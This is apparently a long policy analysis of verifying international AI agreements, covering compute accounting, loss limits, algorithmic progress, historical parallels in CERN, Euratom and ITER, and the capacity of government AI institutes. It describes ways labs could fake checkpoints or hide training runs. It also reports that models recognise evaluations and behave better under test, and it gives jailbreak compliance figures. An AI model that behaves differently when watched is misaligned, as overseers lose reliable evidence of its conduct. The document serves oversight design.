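2. Inspectors work out how many operations the run needed. For an ordinary language model, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which here gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵.
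3. They pick stretches of the run at random, start from the checkpoint at the beginning of each stretch and repeat the training. They should arrive at nearly the same weights as the next checkpoint. If the run has 1,000 stretches and the lab faked a tenth of them, repeating 30 gives about a 96 percent chance of finding a fake, for 3 percent of the original compute.
4. They measure how long the chips were working, for instance with electricity meters. In this case it is 20,000 chips × 2,160 hours, or 43.2 million chip-hours.
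5. They compare that total with what the declared run should have taken. The number of chip-hours accounted for is the declared operations divided by (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization), where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. If each chip can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and a good team reaches 50 percent utilization, the run accounts for 33.3 million chip-hours.
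6. They ask about the other 9.9 million. The lab may simply have been inefficient, or it may have used the time for a secret run of up to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The fifth step needs up-to-date knowledge of engineering. If inspectors believed that nobody could do better than 40 percent utilization, the declared run would account for 41.7 million chip-hours and almost nothing would look wrong. A lab that had secretly learned to reach 50 percent could finish the declared run in fewer chip-hours and use the rest for a large hidden run. But utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, and Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches about half of that, so a secret improvement could hide at most about as much computing as the lab declared. Inspectors could reduce the amount a lab could hide by hiring engineers who have recently run large clusters, or by comparing the chips' pattern of power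 use with the pattern expected from the declared work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes starting with simpler checks to save effort. Inspectors would first rule out clusters whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. They could then use coarse measurements such as power draw to tell training from the everyday use of finished models, and rerun parts of the computation where they needed more certainty.

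Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them. They expect governments could get around those three until researchers solve a long list of problems. For instance, a lab might construct checkpoints that pass the repeat test even though the training never happened. The other three layers, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, could start much sooner because large projects involve so many people. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on its first Gemini models. These layers will weaken as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people are involved.

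The missing research is mostly in computer security and hardware. An overseer could lead in these fields without training a frontier model, much as the test-ban organization leads in detecting explosions without designing bombs. So the verification papers support giving an overseer a research mandate, but for work on sensors, tamper-proof equipment and ways to catch faked records.

### What a compute count can miss

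An accurate count shows how much computing went into a model, but not how well the lab used it or what the model can do. The count also becomes less reliable if labs can spread a training run over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the core problem with exempting small clusters. If the rules ignored any site with fewer than 1,000 chips, a lab could link 30 such sites and have more computing power than the 20,000-chip cluster in the example. Baker and colleagues think tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers would still work against this. They concede that a network of thousands of consumer devices would defeat checks based on AI chips, though it would probably involve many people who might talk.

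Labs can also improve a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems or following instructions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

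A rule that counts every operation in training would include reinforcement learning but not the compute that users spend on a finished model, and many recent models give better answers when they run for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time labs began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer. These changes came too close together to separate their effects easily. One of its four measures, a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This suggests that what a model can do depends partly on how much time and what tools its user gives it.

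An overseer would therefore have to monitor the large-scale use of models as well as their training. The same sensors could do some of that monitoring. But a small group running a powerful model for a few days might use too little compute to distinguish from measurement error, and Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

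Governments use compute thresholds because they can apply them before a model exists. Belfield points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. When he wrote, governments had begun to settle on 10²⁶ operations as the level for extra scrutiny. Algorithmic progress undermines any fixed threshold, because better methods reach the same capability with less compute.

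It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, estimated that it had been halving about every eight months, or falling about 2.8-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest a slower rate. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

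That estimate may be too low for frontier labs. The experiments behind it used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold, and covered only public pretraining methods. The finding about data also matters for inspection, because if most of the gain comes from choosing and cleaning text, inspectors who study a lab's algorithms but never see its data will miss most of its progress.

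Falling prices are a poor substitute for these estimates because the price of using a model also depends on competition, chip costs and how efficiently the company runs it for customers. The price can fall tenfold in a year even if training such a model takes as much compute as before.

To illustrate what these rates would mean, suppose an overseer is 18 months behind the labs and sets its compute threshold by the methods it knows. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an overseer *t* years behind sets its threshold *r*ᵗ times too high. With a threefold annual fall and an 18-month lag, the threshold is 3^1.5, or about 5.2, times too high.

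| Yearly fall in compute needed | Error after 18 months | Where a threshold of 10²⁶ should be | Time until the threshold is twice too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2.6 times too high | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Threefold | 5.2 times too high | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 8 months |
| Tenfold | 32 times too high | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |

The tenfold rate is an assumption. At the threefold rate, a lab could train the dangerous model openly with about a fifth of the permitted compute. Inspectors could do every check correctly and still report that the lab had followed the rules.

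The overseer could avoid much of this error without learning the new methods. If it expects a threefold fall each year, it can write a treaty that lowers the threshold by the same factor. The threshold would then be wrong only if the overseer had misjudged the rate. If the true rate were tenfold, the threshold would be about six times too high after 18 months, whereas a fixed threshold would be about 32 times too high. If the true rate were 1.9-fold, the threshold would be about half what it should be, and the rules would cover harmless runs. Measuring the rate therefore matters more than inventing the methods, at least while progress is steady.

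Automatic cuts cannot continue forever. If the threshold fell threefold a year, it would drop from 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁴ in about three and a half years, and 1,000 chips like those in the earlier example could reach that in two months. Enforcement would spread from a few giant companies to universities and ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues accept that no overseer could keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should concentrate on the newest capabilities, so that others have time to prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

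### OpenAI's pretraining record

Outsiders usually know little about how quickly methods are improving inside a frontier lab. OpenAI made an exception on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

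GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On a geometric average, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a 37 percent chance, GPT-4 gave it 40 percent, and the later model gave it 47 percent. The seemingly small improvement from GPT-4 to the later model accompanied a large change in what the models could do.

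Two days later, the evaluation organization METR published an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. METR fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A lab starting from 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

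Explanations for the change differ. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. On this view, the fast rate may not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI concedes the test sample is small. Two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

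If the backlog explanation is right, an overseer that relied on public information, such as OpenAI's released models, would have seen little progress in pretraining for two years while the company accumulated the research behind the later jump. An overseer that lowered its threshold on a fixed schedule would have been too strict at first and then suddenly too lenient.

METR could find the acceleration without a frontier laboratory because OpenAI chose to publish 13 numbers with dates. But the change began around February and the numbers came out in late November, so outsiders learned its size about nine months late. Pachocki says that publishing took some consideration because it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. A company less willing to reveal its position could have kept the numbers private.

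The record also omits training compute, the figure an overseer would want most. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against it. If a lab needed 10²⁶ operations to reach a certain loss one January and 3 × 10²⁵ the next, its methods had become about 3.3 times as efficient in a year. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's acceleration came from better methods and how much from bigger runs. If labs had to report both loss and compute for every large run, an overseer could correct its threshold without learning how they had improved their methods.

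### Limiting loss instead of compute

Pachocki would also use loss, together with other measurements, to set "common limits" that labs would agree not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. A loss limit is attractive for an overseer because loss measures the result of pretraining, so the limit doesn't go out of date when somebody finds a way to reach the same result with less compute.

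A limit on pre-training loss would be harder to check than a compute limit. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). If a company splits the same text into 30 percent more tokens and predicts it equally well overall, its loss per token falls from 0.76 to 0.58. Measuring loss per character would remove this particular problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

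Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A model that gave the letter Z no chance of appearing would have an infinite measured loss on ordinary text, even if it were extremely capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They want competent technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company stops training its models to predict one token at a time. An auditor who had never trained a large model would find it hard to tell whether the company had changed its method honestly or to hide what the model could do.

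Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and called loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A cap on pretraining would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Labs could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the idea as part of a broader agreement, because it would gain time and the parties could improve the rules later.

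Discoveries that labs make but don't use while under a cap have been described as an overhang. If labs obeyed a cap for 18 months while their methods improved threefold a year, they could afterward get about 5.2 times as much out of the same computers. The discoveries might also leak to somebody who had never accepted the cap. An overseer that checked only finished models would see full compliance for 18 months and have no warning of the jump. It would need to see the labs' smaller experiments, where most new methods first appear.

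### Judging danger and revising the rules

Compute and loss matter only as proxies for whether a particular model could do serious harm. Government institutes already test for this, and the work requires more judgment than counting. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognizes a test of its behavior may behave better there than elsewhere. Pachocki expects this problem to grow as loss falls.

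Inspectors who know only last year's models may trust a test that no longer works. To design a better one, they have to experiment on a current model, and perhaps study its weights and how it was trained. They could do this with a lab's model before its release, if the lab let them. If they trained a model of their own instead, some of what they learned might not apply to the lab's model.

An overseer's own laboratory would help most with ideas that no lab has yet used in a large run, since chip counts and loss curves will not reveal them. Frontier researchers may see the significance of a small experiment that an auditor would overlook, and they may think of a dangerous shortcut themselves. But labs have many more people looking for such shortcuts, and the overseer's researchers would find a secret one only if they happened to have the same idea. An inspector with the right to read a lab's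 experiment records would be more likely to find it, but only if the inspector understood them.

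## When international laboratories lead and when they lag

An overseer that ran its own laboratory would learn about new methods early only if the laboratory kept up with the frontier labs. Two European organizations of the 1950s give the best evidence on whether governments can build such a laboratory. CERN began well behind its American rivals in particle physics and eventually overtook them. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, set up a nuclear research center a few years later, and by the late 1960s its members could not agree on what the center was for. Five of Euratom's six members were also founding members of CERN, so differences between governments explain little of the contrast.

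### Why European states built CERN

Physicists study the particles inside atoms with accelerators, which speed particles up and smash them into a target or into each other. After the Second World War, the best accelerators were American. Guzzetti (1995) writes in *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* that the research had become too expensive for any single European country. CERN's founders wanted to restore European physics, stop the best young scientists from leaving for the United States and advance European unity, according to Physics Today (2004).

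In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi told a UNESCO meeting in Florence that the United States would support scientific cooperation in Europe. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 had already made American secrecy less useful. The French physicist Pierre Auger and others then drafted a plan for the world's most powerful accelerator, meant to exceed the 6 billion electronvolts expected from a machine being built at Berkeley. Twelve governments signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it took effect in September 1954.

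CERN's organizers avoided the parts of nuclear research that governments cared about most. They did not propose a reactor, because the governments would probably never have agreed on one. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Yet Guzzetti notes that the scientists who played down any connection with the bomb also took advantage of governments' interest in possible long-term military uses. Governments thought the research could be useful, but that any benefits were distant enough to share.

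### Cash from governments and scientists from universities

Member states' contributions to CERN for 2026 come to 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20 percent, Britain 15 percent, France 13 percent and Italy 10 percent, according to the laboratory. Such contributions made up about 85 percent of its revenue in 2025. Each country has one vote on the governing council however much it pays, and most decisions need only a simple majority.

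CERN employs about 3,700 people, who design, build and run the machines. More than 12,400 scientists from other institutions use them. Most of these visitors keep their jobs at universities and national laboratories, so a university can send its best physicists to CERN without losing them. Guzzetti quotes a comparison of CERN to a pump rather than a magnet, because people return home with new skills instead of staying. At the end of 2024, 2,101 of the visiting scientists came from institutes in the United States and 472 from China, according to CERN (2025), although neither country is a member.

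People also compete for the permanent jobs. More than 21,000 applied for staff vacancies in 2025 and CERN hired 218, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). CERN did not have this appeal at the start, when it had made no discoveries.

### How long it took CERN to lead

A list of major discoveries at accelerators shows how slowly CERN caught up.

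| Year | Discovery | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Antiproton | Berkeley |
| 1962 | A second kind of neutrino | Brookhaven |
| 1973 | Weak neutral currents, a predicted effect of the weak nuclear force | CERN |
| 1974 | Charm quark | Brookhaven and Stanford |
| 1977 | Bottom quark | Fermilab |
| 1983 | W and Z, the particles that carry the weak force | CERN |
| 1995 | Top quark | Fermilab |
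| 2012 | Higgs boson | CERN |

CERN's first success on this list came 19 years after its founding. In its early years, American laboratories beat it to the big discoveries, according to Physics World's *CERN* (2004). A better machine alone was not enough to solve the problem. In 1971 CERN became the first laboratory to collide two beams of protons, but three years later American physicists found the charm quark with other machines. CERN's detectors at the time mainly recorded particles that flew off close to the line of the beams, while the evidence for the new quark would have been in particles flying off sideways.

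CERN's discovery of the W and Z particles is the clearest case of it winning a race against well-funded competitors. American physicists had expected their own machines to find the W. The Italian physicist Carlo Rubbia persuaded CERN to convert its largest accelerator into a proton-antiproton collider, and his Dutch colleague Simon van der Meer had invented a way to make the antiproton beam dense enough. Rubbia announced the W in January 1983, and CERN found the Z four months later.

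American decisions helped CERN after that. In October 1993 the US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a much larger machine in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Michael Riordan, a historian of physics, writes that this ended more than four decades of American leadership in the field. CERN was planning the Large Hadron Collider, which would be only 40 percent as powerful as the Texas machine, according to TIME's *The $2 Billion Hole*. But it could go in a tunnel CERN had already dug, and one physicist managed the project from 1993 until its completion in 2008. Physics World also credits the project's success to contributions from more than 20 nations and the lack of direct political interference. Fermilab still had the most powerful collider in the world until CERN's new one overtook it in 2009.

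### Three explanations for CERN's success

People usually explain CERN's lead by the cost of the machines, the lack of military or commercial value in the results, and the openness of the work.

European governments joined forces because of the cost, but this did not put them ahead of the United States, which could afford its own accelerators and made four of the six discoveries in the table before 1990. High costs gave CERN an advantage only when the next machine became more expensive than Congress was willing to fund. Erich Bloch, a former head of the US National Science Foundation, told TIME that no single country could afford such a project. High costs therefore help an international laboratory to lead only if they deter its strongest rival, as well as its members, from building alone.

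Openness cannot explain the lead either, since the American laboratories also published their results, but it does help to explain how CERN attracted physicists. Physicists build careers on publications, so few would spend years on an experiment they were not allowed to write about. According to CERN, Rolf Heuer, then its director-general, said that the commitments to pure research and publication had made the laboratory attractive and kept collaboration peaceful. They did not keep politics out entirely, and CERN ended its cooperation with Russia and Belarus in 2024, following decisions its council made in 2022.

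CERN's history provides little evidence about the effect of having no military or commercial value, because its American rivals worked on the same physics. Euratom is a more useful case because it supported both research that companies hoped to sell and research that was decades from any market, with the same governments in charge of both.

### Ispra and the ORGEL reactor

The six governments signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, when many people expected atomic energy to transform industry. Three experts appointed by the governments thought nuclear power stations with a capacity of 15 million kilowatts could be running within ten years. By 1968 the members had 2.2 million kilowatts of capacity.

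The Euratom treaty provided for a Joint Research Centre and a five-year research program with a budget equivalent to 215 million US dollars. This was less than a quarter of what the member states were spending on the same kinds of research at home. Euratom gave up the idea of building a new center and took over national sites instead. In 1959 Italy agreed to hand over the largest, at Ispra, which it was still building. Three smaller sites followed in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, but France and Euratom never agreed on a transfer of the French center at Grenoble.

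Euratom paid well but had trouble recruiting. Guzzetti attributes this mostly to political uncertainty, which made a career in a national laboratory look safer. Physicists who wanted to work at CERN seldom had to choose between it and a career in a national laboratory.

Ispra's main project was ORGEL, a reactor named after the French words for "organic" and "heavy water." Heavy water slowed the neutrons without absorbing many of them, so the reactor could run on natural uranium instead of enriched fuel, which Europe would have had to buy from the United States. An organic liquid, similar to oil, carried the heat away. Euratom planned to measure neutron behavior in a small test assembly, then build an experimental reactor called ESSOR, and finally a prototype power station. ORGEL and the Ispra laboratories, which mostly worked on it, received 132 million of the 425 million units in the program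 for 1963 to 1967.

Euratom chose the design partly because national programs had paid little attention to it. *Euratom's Research Activities*, an account of the project, describes independent work outside the national plans as a way for Euratom "to support its judgment." This is close to the 1946 argument from knowledge. But a laboratory that works only on what its members leave alone learns least about the technology they are developing. In the 1960s the members argued over whether to build American reactors, cooled by ordinary water, or French and British ones, cooled by gas. The Euratom Commission, the organization's executive, said in 1966 that neither type had a decisive advantage. The American type soon won, even in France. Guzzetti thinks the Commission was trying to stay neutral, so better research might not have changed its answer.

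ORGEL never found a customer. Euratom first presented it to nuclear companies in October 1965, years after they had made their basic investment decisions, and could not show that it would be cheaper than what they already had. When the Commission asked for bids to design the prototype in 1967, only the consortium that had built ESSOR replied. The governments abandoned the project in June 1969, and ESSOR went to the Italian state.

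### What the members kept at home

The center's money troubles began as a dispute over who would benefit. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg feared that Euratom's research would mainly help French and German industry, so they demanded a *juste retour*, or fair return, meaning contracts in proportion to their payments. France wanted the money to go to the most experienced centers and complained that Euratom had scattered its laboratories to please everyone. Germany disliked state control of the industry, and each government had a veto.

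In 1965 the Commission asked for an extra 50 million units of account to cover rising prices and got 5.5 million. Governments also began approving expenses month by month, which made it impossible to start anything new. They did not agree on another multiyear program until February 1973. Altiero Spinelli, who became commissioner for research in 1970, found that the upkeep of buildings and equipment took almost 80 percent of the center's budget. When he proposed making it easier to move staff or end their contracts, workers at Ispra went on strike for twelve days.

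Meanwhile the members kept the most valuable work in their own programs. France did its military research outside Euratom and built its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte after the six members dropped a plan for a joint one. Germany developed a successful reactor industry using American licenses. Guzzetti concludes that governments gave Euratom their most uncertain projects. In 1972 they spent about 4.5 billion units of public money on civil and military research of all kinds, and only 91 million, or 2 percent, went to joint European programs.

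Fusion research went much better. Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, and a working power station was still far off. Euratom signed contracts with the main national fusion laboratories, contributed money and sent its own scientists to work there. According to Guzzetti, fusion was the only field in which Euratom could coordinate all the main centers from the beginning. The work continued through the crisis and led to the Joint European Torus, a large shared experiment that the members set up in 1978.

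The comparison supports the idea that governments share research more willingly when nobody expects to sell the results soon. It is not a clean test, because the fusion scientists also stayed in their national laboratories, as CERN's visitors do. Euratom may have succeeded partly by working through laboratories that already had good scientists.

### Did the research center make Euratom's inspectors better?

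Euratom also has its own safeguards inspectors, so it combines research and inspection, as the 1946 consultants wanted. But the two functions belong to different departments of the European Commission.

The center's help is easiest to see at La Hague, in northern France, where a plant recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel. A plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, roughly the scale of La Hague, recovers about 10 tonnes of plutonium. A 0.1 percent measurement error would be about 10 kilograms, more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Inspectors need very precise measurements soon after taking a sample.

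The Commission's energy department owns a laboratory inside the plant, and scientists from the research center's Karlsruhe site run it. Having the laboratory on site avoids the cost and delay of transporting radioactive samples, according to the Joint Research Centre's *High accuracy analytical measurements safeguards*. The center also trains inspectors, develops surveillance equipment and supplies reference materials of exactly known composition for checking the accuracy of measurements. The European Union's diplomatic service calls this support crucial to the inspectors' annual conclusions (EEAS, 2022).

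The European Union is judging its own work here, and the IAEA obtains many of the same services from a network of outside laboratories. Still, the center has probably made the inspectors faster and more accurate. The benefit came from its specialists in plutonium and measurement, and nothing suggests that developing ORGEL helped inspectors. The center became more useful to them after the 1973 program moved it away from industrial reactor development and toward safety and public services. This case favors giving an AI overseer the narrower research mandate, which covers sensors and tests but not frontier models.

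Doing research did not help Euratom's inspectors get access. In 1961 Euratom's president, Étienne Hirsch, complained to Charles de Gaulle that France was obstructing checks at its nuclear sites, and pointed out that the treaty allowed Euratom to ask for the information. De Gaulle replied that France would not give defense information to anyone, least of all Euratom, and then blocked Hirsch's reappointment.

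### ITER and the cost of sharing out the work

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows how slowly an international project can move even when its members agree on the goal. ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The reactor is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

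ITER's members contribute mostly by supplying components, systems or buildings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This gives each member's companies experience in fusion technology, but parts made on different continents have to fit together, and one late or faulty part can hold up the whole machine. Becoulet, a senior scientist there, attributes the latest delay to late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans.

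ITER was once due to create its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. The date later moved to 2025, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Under the current schedule, Baseline 2024, research will start in 2034 with a more complete machine. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel needed for full fusion power, has moved from 2035 to 2039. The members were still working to this schedule when their council met in June 2026, according to ITER (2026).

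### Whether AI meets the conditions for an international lead

CERN, Euratom and ITER suggest five conditions under which an international laboratory is likely to lead:

1. The necessary machines cost more than any rival is willing to pay.
2. The results have little military or commercial value in the near future.
3. Good researchers can take part without giving up their jobs at home.
4. The field moves slowly enough for governments to make decisions and for a new laboratory to learn.
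5. The laboratory controls its own money and design, and no single member can block it.

AI does not currently meet the first condition. Private companies own the largest machines and keep building bigger ones because they expect to earn the money back. That could change if costs keep rising at the rate Belfield estimated, because investors may eventually refuse to pay, as Congress did in 1993. But a government that considered AI vital to its security might then support its own companies before joining an international project.

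The second condition is even further from being met. Companies sell access to frontier models, and armed forces want to use them. Governments with strong AI companies would have the same reason that France and Germany had with reactors to hold back their best work. An international laboratory might be left with methods that companies had tried and rejected or did not think worth trying. It would have a better chance of leading in fields where companies gain less from secrecy, such as testing models or detecting hidden training runs.

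Some researchers, particularly those from universities and government institutes, could join an AI laboratory without leaving their jobs. This would be harder for staff of frontier labs, because an engineer who explained how a company trains its models would be giving away trade secrets. Particle physicists can discuss everything that happens at CERN with colleagues back home. The joint appointments that Ho and colleagues proposed for safety researchers would probably work only for subjects that companies were willing to discuss.

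The speed of AI progress is a serious obstacle. CERN took 19 years to make its first major discovery, and it could take that long because a good accelerator stays useful for decades. CERN expects to run the upgraded Large Hadron Collider until 2041. Suppose the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, and a project slips by nine years, as ITER did when its planned start moved from 2025 to 2034. If the project kept its original methods, it would need 3⁹, or almost 20,000, times as much compute as a competitor using the latest ones. An AI laboratory could avoid most of this disadvantage by buying standard chips and updating its methods as it went along, but only if governments let it make such decisions in weeks.

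Governments could meet the fifth condition in the laboratory's charter by agreeing to pay in cash, decide by majority vote and leave purchases to the director. An AI laboratory would have less need than ITER to divide up construction, because it could buy its chips from existing suppliers. Members would still argue over which country got the data center and whose companies got the contracts, and Ispra shows how much damage those arguments can do.

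A legal monopoly like the one proposed for MAGIC would get around the first two conditions, because no rival could lawfully build a larger machine or keep frontier work for itself. Euratom had a partial monopoly of this kind. Its treaty gave the Community ownership of its members' special fissile material and a supply agency the exclusive right to arrange contracts for nuclear materials. Guzzetti reports that in practice the governments never recognized that monopoly.

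## Whether an AI overseer could get staff, compute and access

Governments' AI security institutes test frontier models but do not train their own, so they are the closest existing example of an AI overseer that relies on other people's models. The British institute has a large technical staff but no legal powers. The European Union's AI Office has few people to use its strong legal powers. The American center has a small budget, but its government has a lot of influence over the companies.

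### What the institutes have to work with

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 as a research organization within the government. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million to award in grants, and priority access to a public computing program worth more than £1.5 billion. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government pledged the institute £240 million in the 2025 spending review, which set budgets for several years. Between them, its chief technology officer, chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

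The institute relies on the labs' goodwill for access to their models, and only new legislation would let it compel them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They still call the institute highly effective and credit its tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

The American counterpart is a center within NIST, the federal standards agency. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government has since adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, and NIST now calls the center the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

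The center works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Government staff can test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and considers this too little for its job.

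The EU's AI Office can compel companies to provide what the other two bodies have to request. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to require documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, obtain access to the models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the limit would be about $2 billion. The AI Act, which grants these powers, also lets the Office ask for source code and appoint independent experts.

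But the Office is short of experts. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In 2025 it had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported. A study by the organization Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office's workload also grew in July 2026, when it became solely responsible for overseeing AI systems built by the company that developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That presumably includes the best-known chatbots.

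Ten other countries have set up bodies like the British institute, often with its help. The institutes and the EU AI Office formed an international network that compares methods and runs joint tests. Several institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. The network has no power to inspect anyone, so each member gets only the access its own government has arranged. The members ran their first joint test in November 2024 on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had already let anyone download.

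An international overseer could borrow people from these institutes, as the IAEA borrows experts from national laboratories. But the institutes work for their own governments. The American center's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." An inspector on loan from the center would find it hard to recommend tighter limits on American companies, and other countries would have reason to doubt a report that cleared those companies.

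### What their tests have found

A recent AI Security Institute study measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged behind closed ones at hacking. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An overseer would want measurements like this to estimate how long governments have to prepare between the release of a closed model with a dangerous ability and the release of a similar open-weight one, which nobody can recall.

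The US center's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center didn't need permission from DeepSeek or the Chinese government to run the test, because DeepSeek had published the models' weights.

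As safeguards improve, an overseer would need more expert time to examine each new AI model as thoroughly as the last. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarizes two years of the institute's tests. Experts there look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to hours.

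Testers also need a lot of compute. A model given more computing time may complete an attack it would otherwise leave unfinished, so a test run with too little compute can make the model look safer than it is. In July 2026 the British institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

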